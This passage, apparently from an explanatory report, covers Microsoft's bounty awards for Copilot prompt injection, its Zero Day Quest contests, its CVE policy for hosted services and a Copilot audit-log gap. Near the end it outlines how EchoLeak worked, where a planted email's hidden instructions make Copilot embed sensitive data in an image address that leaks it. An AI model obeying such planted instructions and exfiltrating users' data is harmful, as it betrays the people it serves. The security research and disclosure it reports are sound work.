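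Prompt injection fits these words. It is a category of vulnerability, and Microsoft is investigating broad mitigations for it. No general fix exists, so the investigation could continue indefinitely. On a literal reading, Microsoft could refuse to pay for any prompt injection for as long as language models work the way they do now.

That reading can't be right as a general rule, because inference manipulation has its own row in the award table. More plausibly, Microsoft has particular routes in mind. For example, it might refuse to pay for further leaks through images while it overhauls how Copilot displays outside images, but still pay for leaks by other routes. Microsoft names no patterns on the Copilot page, so a finder may work for weeks before learning that one applies.

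Microsoft gives more detail about its office products, with three examples: flaws that rely on Swagger (a toolset for describing web interfaces), flaws that rely on a certain misconfiguration of the Akamai delivery network, and dependency confusion, which tricks a company's software into fetching an attacker's package in place of an internal one. All three are much narrower than prompt injection, and that supports the narrow reading. They also show that an investigation can last years. Microsoft added the first in January 2021, the second in August 2021 and the third in June 2023, and all three were still on the list in November 2026.

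Other Microsoft statements suggest that it would pay for reports of flaws it already knows about. On the front page of its bounty programme, Microsoft says a first report matters "even if we are already working on a fix". According to the FAQ in its general guidelines, the first outside person to find a flaw is still eligible if Microsoft knows about it internally but hasn't yet fixed it. But earlier in the same guidelines, Microsoft says it must not have already known about the flaw.

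These rules may be compatible if Microsoft pays for an individual bug that it is already fixing and refuses only when the bug belongs to a wider pattern. For prompt injection, that leaves the decision almost entirely to Microsoft, because any single injection is both an individual bug and part of a wider pattern. A dated list of the Copilot patterns under investigation would remove most of this difficulty, and Microsoft already publishes something similar for Outlook and Teams.

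### Microsoft 365 Copilot and In Scope by Default

The Copilot bounty programme has always been for consumer products. In November 2024 Microsoft referred researchers who found flaws in related online services to the Microsoft 365 programme. That programme was poorly suited to reports of prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant. Its list of covered services still did not name the assistant in November 2026. Microsoft rates findings in that programme using only the online services table, and the award table has no row for inference manipulation.

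A finder could try to claim a bounty through a neighbouring product. Outlook and SharePoint are on the list, and so are supporting resources that listed services use, if the flaw affects the service itself. An injection that made Copilot leak a mailbox might qualify as information disclosure in Outlook, which pays $12,000 if the flaw is rated Critical. Microsoft decides which programme a report belongs to, and it has not always accepted this argument. In 2025 the finder of a leak through Mermaid, a text format for diagrams, received no bounty because Microsoft 365 Copilot was out of scope.

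In the year to June 2025, Microsoft did add an AI category to its bounty for other business products, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, which companies use to manage customers and build apps. TechRadar's *Microsoft is paying out some huge rewards for spotting AI security issues* listed inference manipulation among the flaws the new category covered if they were rated Critical or Important.

Microsoft ran a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in the live event of its hacking contest, Zero Day Quest. The scope included Copilot in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. A Critical, high-quality report earned $8,000 for either inference manipulation or information disclosure, and Moderate findings earned nothing. The consumer programme paid the same for a Critical, high-quality report of inference manipulation, but $12,000 for one of information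 disclosure.

By then a more general policy, In Scope by Default, had taken effect. Tom Gallagher, who heads engineering at MSRC, announced it in December 2025 at the Black Hat Europe security conference. Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) explains that a product previously needed a defined scope in some bounty programme, but now any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable impact on Microsoft's online services is eligible. New services are in scope from the day they are released. The policy also covers third-party and open source code, on the grounds that attackers don't care who owns the code they exploit.

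The policy closed the largest gap in bounty coverage for Microsoft 365 Copilot, since a Critical flaw no longer has to fall under a programme that names the product to qualify. It should also cover newer services such as Copilot Cowork without a list update. The policy isn't retroactive. Under the general terms, Microsoft doesn't pay for a flaw reported before its product was covered, even if it adds the product later.

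Under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy, a Complete report earns $5,000 for a Critical flaw and $2,500 for an Important one, unless a specialised programme pays more. The December announcement mentioned only critical flaws. To qualify, a flaw must lead to information disclosure, remote code execution, spoofing or elevation of privilege (gaining rights the attacker shouldn't have). Content issues are still excluded. Unlike the Microsoft 365 programme, this policy refers to the AI bug bar for severity, so a prompt injection that leaks mail from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click should count as Critical.

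That finder can therefore expect $5,000, or $12,000 if Microsoft accepts the leak as a flaw in Outlook. A comparable leak from consumer Copilot earned $8,000 or $12,000 in May 2026. So the likely award is lower for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that reads company contracts and the chief executive's email. This is odd, because Microsoft says its bounties are meant to draw researchers to the places where a leak would do most harm. Microsoft may prefer to spend on Microsoft 365 Copilot mainly through contests, where it controls who takes part and for how long.

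According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the new policy had brought in more than 300 additional reports by August 2026, and Microsoft had awarded more than $800,000. That averages roughly $2,700 per report, close to the standard award for an Important flaw, though Microsoft may not have paid for every report.

### Annual totals

Across all its bounty programmes, Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers in 59 countries in the year to June 2025, its highest total until then. The following year it paid over $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The largest single award was $200,000.

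The number of paid researchers rose by 63% and the total paid by about 18%, so the average researcher's income from Microsoft fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000. The average eligible report in the second year earned around $7,900, though a few very large awards pull that average up. The maximum Copilot award for a prompt injection is almost exactly the same, and it requires a Critical inference manipulation with the best possible report.

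eSecurity Planet attributes part of the growth to AI, which drove a dramatic increase in reports in the second half of the year. This refers to people using AI tools to find and write up flaws in any product, and says nothing about how many of the flaws were in AI products. Someone can use a language model to find an ordinary bug in Windows, and can find a prompt injection in Copilot with nothing but a keyboard. There is no published figure for how many of the 2,531 reports involved AI assistance.

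In response to the increase, Microsoft's November 2026 terms require researchers to verify their findings before submitting them and to take responsibility for anything an AI tool wrote. Microsoft may suspend people who send large numbers of reports that no human has checked.

Microsoft doesn't break down either annual total to show awards for prompt injection, or for Copilot as a whole. The closest figure is the $1.6 million it awarded in the first Zero Day Quest, a contest that covered cloud services as well as Copilot. Microsoft counted that sum in its total for the year to June 2025. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often Microsoft has paid for a prompt injection report, although the award table lists how much it offers for one.

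## Zero Day Quest, the hacking contests of 2025 and 2026

Zero Day Quest is a contest in which Microsoft temporarily pays more than usual for flaws found in its cloud services and AI products. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor has had no time to fix. Microsoft has held the contest twice. It announced the first in November 2024, with an additional $4 million in potential awards, according to Techyes' *Microsoft zero day quest hacking event ai cloud security* (2024).

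Both contests began with a two-month research challenge open to anyone. Microsoft then held an invitation-only live event at its campus in Redmond, Washington, where up to 45 researchers could work with its product teams. Researchers sent their reports to MSRC in the usual way, and Microsoft paid a percentage on top of the ordinary bounty for the flaws it most wanted reported.

The first research challenge ran from 19 November 2024 to 19 January 2025, and the live event from 3 March to 3 April 2025. Microsoft invited the ten highest-ranked researchers from each of its 2024 leaderboards for Azure (its cloud platform), Dynamics and Office to the live event. Everyone else had to qualify through the research challenge, probably including most specialists in prompt injection, since none of these leaderboards was for Copilot.

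### Copilot bonuses in 2025

During the live event, Microsoft paid these bonuses for Copilot flaws of Critical or Important severity.

| Flaw in Copilot | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that exfiltrates a user's data without any user interaction | +100% |
| Running the attacker's code through untrusted input | +100% |
| Leaking sensitive data, such as emails or chats, across tenants or identities | +100% |
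| "Confused deputy" flaws that bypass authentication | +100% |
| All other flaws | +50% |

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access rights the attacker lacks. Microsoft meant server-side request forgery here, where the deputy is one of its own servers.

Microsoft favoured Copilot in its bonuses. Among its other products, only a bypass of multifactor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) earned a 100% bonus, and most other bonuses were 50% or 20%.

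The first entry covers only some of the prompt injections that the AI bug bar rates Critical. An injection that makes Copilot perform a privileged action without a click is as severe as one that steals data without a click, but it would have earned only the 50% bonus unless it also fitted another entry.

The Copilot bonuses applied only to consumer Copilot. Any bonus for the same flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot would have had to come from the programme for office products.

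### One award with its bonus

For example, an invited researcher might have hidden an instruction in a web page that made consumer Copilot send a detail from the user's chats to the researcher's server without a click. If MSRC had rated the flaw Critical and the report had been of high quality, the 100% bonus would have raised the $30,000 award Microsoft offered in December 2024 to $60,000. If the attack had needed one click, the severity would have been Important, and a 50% bonus would have raised the $12,000 award to $18,000.

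These amounts may be too high for March 2025, because Microsoft cut its awards for prompt injection in either January or May of that year. The calculation below therefore uses both the December 2024 amounts and the lower ones that Microsoft offered in May 2026.

| Prompt injection that leaks data | With the December 2024 amounts | With the lower amounts |
|---|---|---|
| No click, Critical, +100% | $30,000 becomes $60,000 | $8,000 becomes $16,000 |
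| One click, Important, +50% | $12,000 becomes $18,000 | $4,000 becomes $6,000 |

Press coverage from February 2025 doesn't settle whether Microsoft had already cut the award for inference manipulation. SecurityWeek reported that Critical Copilot flaws still earned up to $30,000, and included inference manipulation among the eligible types. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* gave code injection and model manipulation as examples of the best-paid flaws. In December inference manipulation had paid as much as model manipulation, so its absence from Techzine's examples is a slight hint that Microsoft had already reduced the award.

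The one-click attack might also have earned the full 100%. Microsoft ruled out user interaction only in the entry for prompt injection, not in the entry for leaks across identities. A finder could argue that a stranger's chats had leaked from one identity to another, whatever the user clicked, and that argument was worth $6,000 at the December amounts.

In April 2025, Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) announced that the "100% award multiplier for all Copilot bounty awards" would remain. This probably refers to November 2024, when Microsoft doubled its AI bounties for the start of the contest, as Techyes reported, and raised the amounts in the Copilot award table on the same day. It can't refer to the live event's bonuses, because many Copilot flaws earned only a 50% bonus there. If the multiplier does date from November, the $30,000 already included it, and the live event doubled that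 amount again.

The promise had little value for prompt injection, because Microsoft cut the award either before making the promise or about a month later. By May 2026 Microsoft no longer mentioned a multiplier in the Copilot bounty rules.

### The $50,000 conversation history

Towards the end of the live event, Microsoft also set "flash challenges", each with a prize for the first researcher to reach a particular target. The Copilot challenge ran from 26 March to 3 April 2025. Microsoft published the ID of one Copilot user and offered $50,000 to the first person to use their own personal account to access that user's conversation history.

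Prompt injection may have been of little use in this challenge. An indirect injection works only when the victim has Copilot read the attacker's content, and Microsoft didn't specify whether anyone would be using the target account. If nobody was, Copilot would not have read the hidden instruction, and the challenge would have tested how well Microsoft's servers keep users' chats separate.

Microsoft did not combine the prize with the ordinary bounty or its bonus. If the December amounts still applied, a researcher could therefore have earned $10,000 more for leaking one detail through a zero-click injection than for accessing another user's entire history.

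The prize was also low compared with those for SharePoint, which stores an organisation's documents, and Exchange, which handles its email. Microsoft offered $100,000 to an outsider who could read a particular document or email in another organisation's tenant, and $50,000 to someone who already had an account in that tenant. The Copilot challenge was closer to the outsider's task, since the two personal accounts had no organisation in common, but the prize was only $50,000. Microsoft did not say in its summary of the event whether anyone had won.

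### The 2026 contest

Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest* (2025) announced the second contest, with up to $5 million in awards. The research challenge ran from 4 August to 4 October 2025, and the live event followed in spring 2026.

The bonuses in this research challenge were simpler. Microsoft added 50% for any Critical flaw and for "high impact scenarios", specific attacks for which some of its bounty programmes pay more. The Copilot programme had no such scenarios, so a Copilot flaw had to be Critical to earn a bonus. A zero-click injection that leaked data would have earned $12,000, the $8,000 award plus half, while a one-click injection would have earned the ordinary $4,000. At the first live event, the same zero-click report had been worth at least $16,000 and possibly $60,000.

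Microsoft also changed how researchers qualified for the live event. One way to qualify was to have submitted more than one valid case and received an award for a Critical or high-impact cloud or AI flaw in the past year. This suited prompt injection researchers better than the 2025 leaderboards had, because a single Critical Copilot award could meet the award requirement.

The other way was to be among the top earners in the research challenge, where prompt injection paid less than code injection. A Critical code injection in Copilot paid $30,000 before the bonus, so someone who reported only zero-click prompt injections needed four of them to earn more than a researcher with one such code injection.

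In both stages, Microsoft prohibited participants from accessing data they did not own or have permission to use, for example by extracting training data, model architectures or model weights. A finder has to extract at least some of this information to demonstrate inferential information disclosure, for which the Copilot programme offers up to $8,000. Finders could presumably stop at a small sample, but Microsoft didn't define how small. Prompt injection is easier to test within the rules, since a researcher can own both the attacking account and the victim's.

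### The temporary Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty

Microsoft offered its first dedicated bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot as part of the 2026 live event. The bounty ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to event participants, who had to test with a work or school account. It covered the assistant on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows and on phones, as well as inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint.

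Most awards for high-quality reports matched those for consumer Copilot. The exception was information disclosure, which paid a third less than in the consumer programme, at most $8,000 for a Critical flaw and $4,000 for an Important one. Inference manipulation paid the same amounts, so a finder earned no more if MSRC classed an injection that leaked mail as information disclosure instead.

Microsoft advertised awards "from $250", but findings rated Moderate earned nothing, so the lowest award was $1,250, for a low-quality report of a flaw rated Important.

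Microsoft's choice of bounty programme could also affect a participant's place in the contest. If Microsoft decided that a flaw belonged to an office application and not to Copilot, it considered the report under another bounty and did not count it towards the event's leaderboard. Which product a prompt injection flaw belongs to is often debatable. For example, when a planted email makes Copilot in Outlook leak a mailbox, an engineer could fix the way Copilot treats the email or the way Outlook displays the answer.

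The exclusions were largely those of the consumer programme. Microsoft left out the rule that sends flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, and added an exclusion for badly designed agents that users had built. It updated the exclusions on 4 March, about halfway through the month-long contest, without recording what had changed. A researcher who chose a target in February could have found that the terms were different by the time the report was ready.

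Microsoft also asked each participant to describe how they expected Copilot to behave. This was useful for prompt injection because it let the finder argue, before MSRC decided, that the behaviour was not by design.

### Results

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | more than 600 | almost 700 |
| Total awarded | more than $1.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Maximum on offer | $4 million | $5 million |
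| Share of the maximum | about 40% | 46% |

The 2025 figures come from Microsoft, which published them before it had finished evaluating all the reports. For 2026, Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2026* (2026) gave the submissions and awards, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* compared them with the $5 million maximum. Microsoft paid for each eligible finding, so it did not guarantee that participants would receive the full amount.

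Awards averaged about $2,700 per submission in 2025 and $3,300 in 2026. Many submissions probably earned nothing, since even a poor report of an Important Copilot flaw was worth $1,250 and a good report of a Critical one was worth several times that. Microsoft capped contest awards at $100,000 per vulnerability, according to ITPro. The 2026 contest accounted for a little over a tenth of all Microsoft's bounties in the year to June 2026, which eSecurity Planet put at $20 million.

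Microsoft also credited the 2026 live event with finding and helping to fix more than 80 high-impact cloud and AI flaws. The total of almost 700 submissions covers the research challenge as well as the live event, so the two figures can't be used to calculate the share of submissions that were high-impact.

Microsoft described these findings only in general terms. Many involved weak identity controls (which establish who someone is and what they may do) or weak isolation between tenants. Combined with other flaws, these weaknesses could have let an attacker move from one organisation's tenant into another's. Researchers also found attack paths that used exposed credentials or chains of server-side request forgery.

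Microsoft did not mention prompt injection in its account of the 2026 results. It did not say how many reports concerned prompt injection or how much it paid for them in either year, and it gave no separate figures for Copilot. Some of the 80 flaws may well have been prompt injections or used one as a step in a longer attack.

Microsoft's silence about prompt injection findings is weak evidence that Copilot resisted such attacks. The contest also covered Azure, Microsoft's identity services and its business software, and participants had good financial reasons to work on something else. Even within Copilot, server-side request forgery paid better than prompt injection. Microsoft also uses the contest to find weaknesses that its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, should address, and this may have influenced which findings it chose to describe.

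### The next contest

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to hold Zero Day Quest every year, and a year later Gallagher called it a core part of the bounty programme. But by early December 2026 Microsoft had not announced a 2027 contest. The research challenge for the 2025 contest opened in November 2024, and the one for the 2026 contest opened in August 2025, so preparations for a live event in spring 2027 would already be behind those for both earlier contests.

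Participants in a third contest would also face the Complete and Not Complete assessments that Microsoft introduced in October 2026. These would make it riskier to rush to report an unreliable injection before the contest closed.

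## CVE numbers for flaws in hosted AI services

A bounty payment is private between Microsoft and the finder, so customers usually learn that Copilot had a flaw only if the finder publishes it or Microsoft gives it a CVE number. The CVE programme dates from 1999, but for most of its history flaws in hosted services rarely got numbers, because customers usually had no fix to install.

The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older guide for CNAs, included a step that distinguished software that customers install or control from software that exists only as an online service.

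In 2019 the programme added rule 7.4.4 for cloud services, which allowed a CVE if the flaw "requires customer or peer action to resolve". Aanchal Gupta, who then headed MSRC, defended Microsoft's use of this rule in a July 2022 post. She wrote that Microsoft gave a cloud flaw a CVE when it had a specific message about what customers or the industry should do.

For other incidents, Microsoft preferred to notify the affected customers directly. Gupta argued that such notices reach the right people, and that limiting who knows the details gives customers time to act before the flaw becomes widely known. The argument about time makes sense when customers need to act, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft should stay silent about a flaw it has already fixed on its own servers.

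### Tenable and the silent fixes

Gupta's post followed a public quarrel with Tenable, a security company. On 10 March 2022, Tenable reported two flaws in Azure Synapse Analytics, Microsoft's data analysis service, and warned that an attacker might use them to reach other customers' data. Microsoft began releasing fixes on 30 April without telling Tenable.

According to TechTarget's *Tenable slams Microsoft over Azure vulnerabilities*, Tenable and Microsoft at first seemed to agree that the Azure flaws were critical. In the last days before disclosure, Microsoft reclassified them as a "best practice recommendation" and declined to pay a bounty or credit the finders. Amit Yoran, Tenable's chief executive, wrote that Microsoft privately acknowledged how severe the flaws were 89 days after the report, and only because Tenable had said it would go public.

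Yoran's main complaint was that Microsoft had not told its customers about the flaws. Without disclosure, he argued, they could not know whether they had been vulnerable or attacked before the fix. Microsoft replied, in The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*, that it had addressed the flaws, that customers didn't need to do anything, and that it assigned CVEs only when they did. This doesn't answer Yoran, because customers still can't tell from a fix whether they were attacked before it.

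It is less clear that a CVE was the right remedy. Bob Huber, Tenable's own chief security officer, told TechTarget that it "may not be the exact answer" for flaws that the provider fixes without involving the user. He wanted some agreed way to identify cloud flaws, but cared more about whether vendors disclosed them at all.

### The change of June 2024

The CVE Program began revising its rules in early 2022, and version 4.0 took effect on 8 August 2024, according to Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*. Microsoft had already changed its policy on 27 June 2024, when Lisa Olson of MSRC announced in *Toward greater transparency* that the company would issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act.

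Olson relied on the new rule 4.2.2.2, which says a CNA should disclose a flaw and assign a CVE if the flaw "has the potential to cause significant harm" or "requires action or risk assessment" from anyone besides the CNA and the vendor. Olson pointed out that either condition is enough, so a sufficiently harmful flaw merits a CVE even if customers have nothing to do.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, contain the same conditions. The programme defines "should" as recommended and "must" as mandatory. It also leaves each CNA to judge how much harm a flaw could do and whether outsiders need to assess the risk. Microsoft can therefore refuse a CVE without breaking rule 4.2.2.2.

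Other rules limit that freedom somewhat. A CNA must not refuse a CVE solely because the technology is cloud or AI. If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign a CVE. Under Rule 4.2.2.1, which Olson did not quote, a CNA should also assign a CVE to any vulnerability within its scope that is public or expected to become public, whatever the severity. That would cover most findings by outside researchers, since they usually want to publish.

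The programme agrees with Microsoft that behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. With some exceptions, it also recommends against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as one. Copilot's filter for hidden instructions in emails seems to be such a technique, so someone who gets an injection past it but achieves nothing further probably would not qualify for a CVE under either set of rules.

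### Marking the CVEs that need no action

Olson acknowledged that some customers would not want to spend time on CVEs that required no action from them. Microsoft therefore added a column to its Security Update Guide, the public list of its vulnerabilities, to show whether customers need to act. It added a matching note to the data that security tools download, so that companies can automatically filter out the CVEs that require no action.

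Microsoft uses the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag for the same purpose in the CVE programme's records. For example, the tag appears in CIRCL's copy of the record for CVE-2026-24307, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw from January 2026. CIRCL is Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

The tag has a slightly different meaning in the programme's rules. A CNA must use it when every known product in the record exists only as a fully hosted service, and must not use it if the flaw also affects software on customers' premises. The tag usually means that customers have nothing to do, but it doesn't guarantee this. If a hosted service had leaked passwords, the record would need the tag even though customers would have to change their passwords. Microsoft's customer-action column is a safer way to filter for flaws that customers need to act on.

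### The audit log that left out files

An audit log records who opened which files and when. Companies use it to investigate leaks and to prove that they control access to sensitive data. According to Microsoft's documentation, organisations with auditing enabled log people's interactions with Copilot automatically.

Normally, when a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log showed that Copilot had accessed the file for that user. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that the log didn't show this if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file. Korman described the case in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) specifies that the log entry lacked the file's name.

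This was not an indirect prompt injection, because the user typed the request and no outsider had planted any text. The user also did not gain access to any new files. But an employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents through Copilot without leaving the usual entry in the log. It could also happen by accident, which is how Korman found the problem while testing a product that relied on the log.

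Korman reported the flaw to MSRC immediately. On 7 July the case's status changed to "Reproducing", and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although MSRC had not announced any work on a fix. When Korman asked what was happening, MSRC moved the case to "Develop" without explanation. On 2 August it told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August.

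Korman then asked about a CVE. MSRC answered that it gives CVEs to fixes "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. That was essentially Microsoft's position in 2022, which it had abandoned for critical flaws in June 2024. Korman replied with a link to the newer policy. MSRC told him he might not have "full visibility" into its approach and gave a different reason, that it had rated the flaw Important, not Critical. Korman had not known that the flaw had a rating.

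Microsoft said in a call on 14 August that it did not itself plan to disclose the flaw. Korman published his account after the agreed date.

### Whether the refusal followed the rules

Korman concedes in a footnote that the refusal was consistent with Microsoft's policy, which promises CVEs only for critical cloud flaws. A German report on the case, heise online's *AI assistant*, was harsher about how Microsoft changed its reasons. The change suggests that at least some MSRC staff were still applying the old rule more than a year after Microsoft replaced it.

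Korman's main objection is to Microsoft's policy of using the severity rating to decide whether customers need to assess a risk. He argues that Microsoft should decide this from the facts of each flaw. His argument is strong in the case of the audit log. A hospital may rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data. Only the hospital can work out which of its investigations or legal duties depended on complete entries, and it can't do so unless it knows that entries were incomplete.

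Rule 4.2.2.1 also recommended a CVE, though it did not require one. Microsoft had set the date on which Korman could publish, so it plainly expected the flaw to become public, and the flaw seems to have met the rule's other conditions too.

The body that supervises a vendor can overrule its refusal to assign a CVE. Under the current rules, once the flaw is public, that body must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, it must have another CNA assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. Microsoft's supervisor is MITRE, the American non-profit that also administers the programme. Korman doesn't mention trying this route.

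### What customers could not find out

Microsoft fixed the flaw. Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the audit record now included the file. But the fix doesn't fill in older records, and heise online noted that companies may no longer be able to trace some of the earlier accesses.

Customers also could not tell how far back the gaps went. Michael Bargury, a founder of the security company Zenity, had already raised the problem in a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Anyone who attended could have used the trick over the following year. A company investigating a leak from that period might see no Copilot entry for a stolen document and wrongly conclude that nobody had used Copilot to read it.

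In 2022 Microsoft offered direct notices as the alternative to CVEs, but customers got neither for this flaw. A targeted notice would have been difficult to write, because the flaw could have affected any organisation that used Copilot and nobody could tell from the log which ones it had affected. For a problem this widespread, a public record seems more practical.

Customers who are never told about a flaw also have little reason to check whether its fix still works. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log certain changes to how agents were shared, published and secured. MSRC rated this Important too, and Microsoft restored the logging by 5 October. Datadog then found that logging for two of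 the four affected events had become unreliable again, and it was still unreliable in March 2026.

### Which Copilot flaws received a CVE

The table below compares eight Copilot CVEs from 2025 and 2026, in roughly the order in which Microsoft published them.

| CVE | MSRC severity | CVSS score | Customer action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | Critical | 9.3 | None |
| CVE-2025-53774 | Critical | 7.5, or probably 6.5 | Probably none |
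| CVE-2026-24307 | Critical | 9.3 | None |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Important | 7.1 | Required |
| CVE-2026-26129 | Critical | 7.5 | None |
| CVE-2026-42824 | Critical | 7.5, or probably 6.5 | None |
| CVE-2026-54130 | Critical | 9.8 | Probably none |
| CVE-2026-24301 | Critical | 8.8 | None |

"Probably none" is an inference from the product running on Microsoft's servers. Dutch IT Channel's *Kritiek zero-daylek in Microsoft 365 Copilot gedicht* confirms that customers had nothing to install for CVE-2026-42824, which allowed data theft with one click. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) lists two more Critical flaws that needed no customer action, CVE-2026-26164 and CVE-2026-33111. Microsoft published both on the same day as CVE-2026-26129.

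CVE-2026-26133 is the only flaw in the table rated Important, so Microsoft does not reserve CVEs for Critical flaws. It is also the only one that required customers to act, as Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26133 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* confirms. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133*, an entry in a security company's vulnerability database, lists 20 affected apps, including Outlook, Word and Teams on phones. Customers had to update these apps, so the flaw qualified for a CVE on the grounds that applied in 2022.

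Microsoft's practice in these cases fits what it told Korman. A Copilot flaw received a CVE if it was Critical or if customers had to do something. None of the eight was an Important flaw that Microsoft could fix entirely on its own servers. A list of published CVEs can't show how many such flaws Microsoft fixed without issuing a CVE.

### Why the CVSS score does not decide

CVE-2026-26133 probably has a higher score than two of the Critical flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) and *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) both give a main score of 7.5 and a temporal score of 5.7. A temporal score adjusts the main score for factors such as whether a working exploit is known and whether a fix exists. For both flaws, the formula multiplies the main score by 0.91 and 0.95 and rounds up to one decimal place. A main score of 7.5 would give a temporal score of 6.5, whereas a main score of 6.5 gives the listed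 5.7. Microsoft's main score for both flaws is therefore probably 6.5, and the 7.5 probably comes from someone else.

The same thing seems to have happened with CVE-2026-24307. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) gives a score of 7.5, while Microsoft's score is 9.3. A company that sorts its work by CVSS score could thus rank the same Copilot flaw quite differently depending on which database it uses.

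MSRC's severity rating determines whether a flaw in a hosted service gets a CVE, but the line between Important and Critical isn't always clear. Microsoft's CVSS data lists both CVE-2026-24307 and CVE-2026-24301 as requiring user interaction. Under the AI bug bar, a prompt injection that needs interaction is Important, but MSRC rated both flaws Critical. It may have used another severity table, or it may define interaction differently in the bug bar than in CVSS. If MSRC had rated the flaws Important, Microsoft's policy would not have promised a CVE for either, so the definition of user interaction can determine whether Microsoft tells the public about a flaw.

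### How little a record contains

The record for CVE-2026-26133 in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists the version of the Android Copilot app that fixes the flaw, so an administrator can check whether employees' phones have that version.

Records for hosted services give much less detail. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists the product, a general type of weakness, the finder and the scores. It records that nobody had disclosed or exploited the flaw before publication, but it doesn't explain the attack or give the dates when Copilot was vulnerable. The advisory for CVE-2026-24301, a flaw in consumer Copilot, is similar. In it, Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that the CVE's purpose is "to provide further transparency".

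Different flaws can have identical descriptions. CVE-2026-42824 and CVE-2026-54130 share a single sentence: missing authentication for a critical function lets an attacker disclose information over a network. Yet STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-54130* (2026) gives a score of 9.8, partly because the flaw is rated as also having a high impact on integrity and availability. That is odd for a flaw that Microsoft classes as information disclosure, and the description doesn't explain how it could alter data or put a service out of action.

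It is also hard to tell which of these flaws involve prompt injection. Microsoft describes CVE-2026-26133 as "AI command injection", which is fairly clear. But it files both this flaw and CVE-2026-24301 under command injection, a category that also covers ordinary attacks in which someone slips commands to a program. Anyone counting Copilot's prompt injection flaws from the CVE list alone would have to guess.

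### Noise for defenders, and a public record

The main argument against CVEs that need no customer action is that there are now so many. 三村 (2026) reported in *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正* that Microsoft published 18 for its hosted services on 17 September 2026. Seven had the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, and a command injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-85885, scored 9.9. Customers had nothing to install for any of the 18, and Microsoft knew of no attacks.

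A security team that investigates every score above 9 could lose much of a day to such a list, and might be late in reaching a flaw it has to patch. Microsoft's customer-action column largely solves this for teams that use it. It doesn't help much with managers who read about a 10.0 in the news and want to know whether the company is safe.

Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* argues for paying attention anyway. It covers another batch, from May 2026, which included a flaw in Power Pages, a tool employees use to build public websites connected to company data. Microsoft can fix the tool, but it can't tell a company whether a forgotten site exposes too many records. Customers still have to find out whether the flaw exposed them and whether to review their logs, and they can limit what an attacker could reach through the next flaw. With Copilot,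 a company might reduce the number of files each employee can open.

This argument is weaker in practice than in principle because Microsoft gives customers so few details. An administrator who reads the record for CVE-2026-26129 learns that Copilot could have leaked information, but not which weeks of logs to examine or what to look for in them. Even a start and end date for the flaw would help considerably.

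The case for a public record is stronger. The credited finder of CVE-2026-26129 works for Microsoft, so without a CVE the flaw might never have become public. Outside researchers can at least write about their own findings, as Korman did. Sometimes customers mainly need to know that a flaw existed. One sentence saying that, before 18 August 2025, Copilot's audit log could omit files would have warned them not to treat a missing entry as proof that nobody had read the file.

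## EchoLeak and ReLeak, data theft by email without a click

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a company that specialised in protecting AI systems, reported to Microsoft that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's data. The recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The leak happened when the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work. The researchers called the attack EchoLeak, and Microsoft gave it the number CVE-2025-32711.

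MSRC rated EchoLeak Critical. Of the published Copilot flaws, it probably most clearly fits the bug bar's top rating for prompt injection, because an attacker could take another user's data with no interaction by that user.

### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot collects emails as well as files before it answers a question, so an attacker can send an email that seems relevant and have the model read it along with the company's own documents. The EchoLeak email contained instructions that made Copilot pick out sensitive information from the material it had collected and put it into a web address in its answer. The user's browser then automatically contacted that address to load an image, which sent the information to the attacker.

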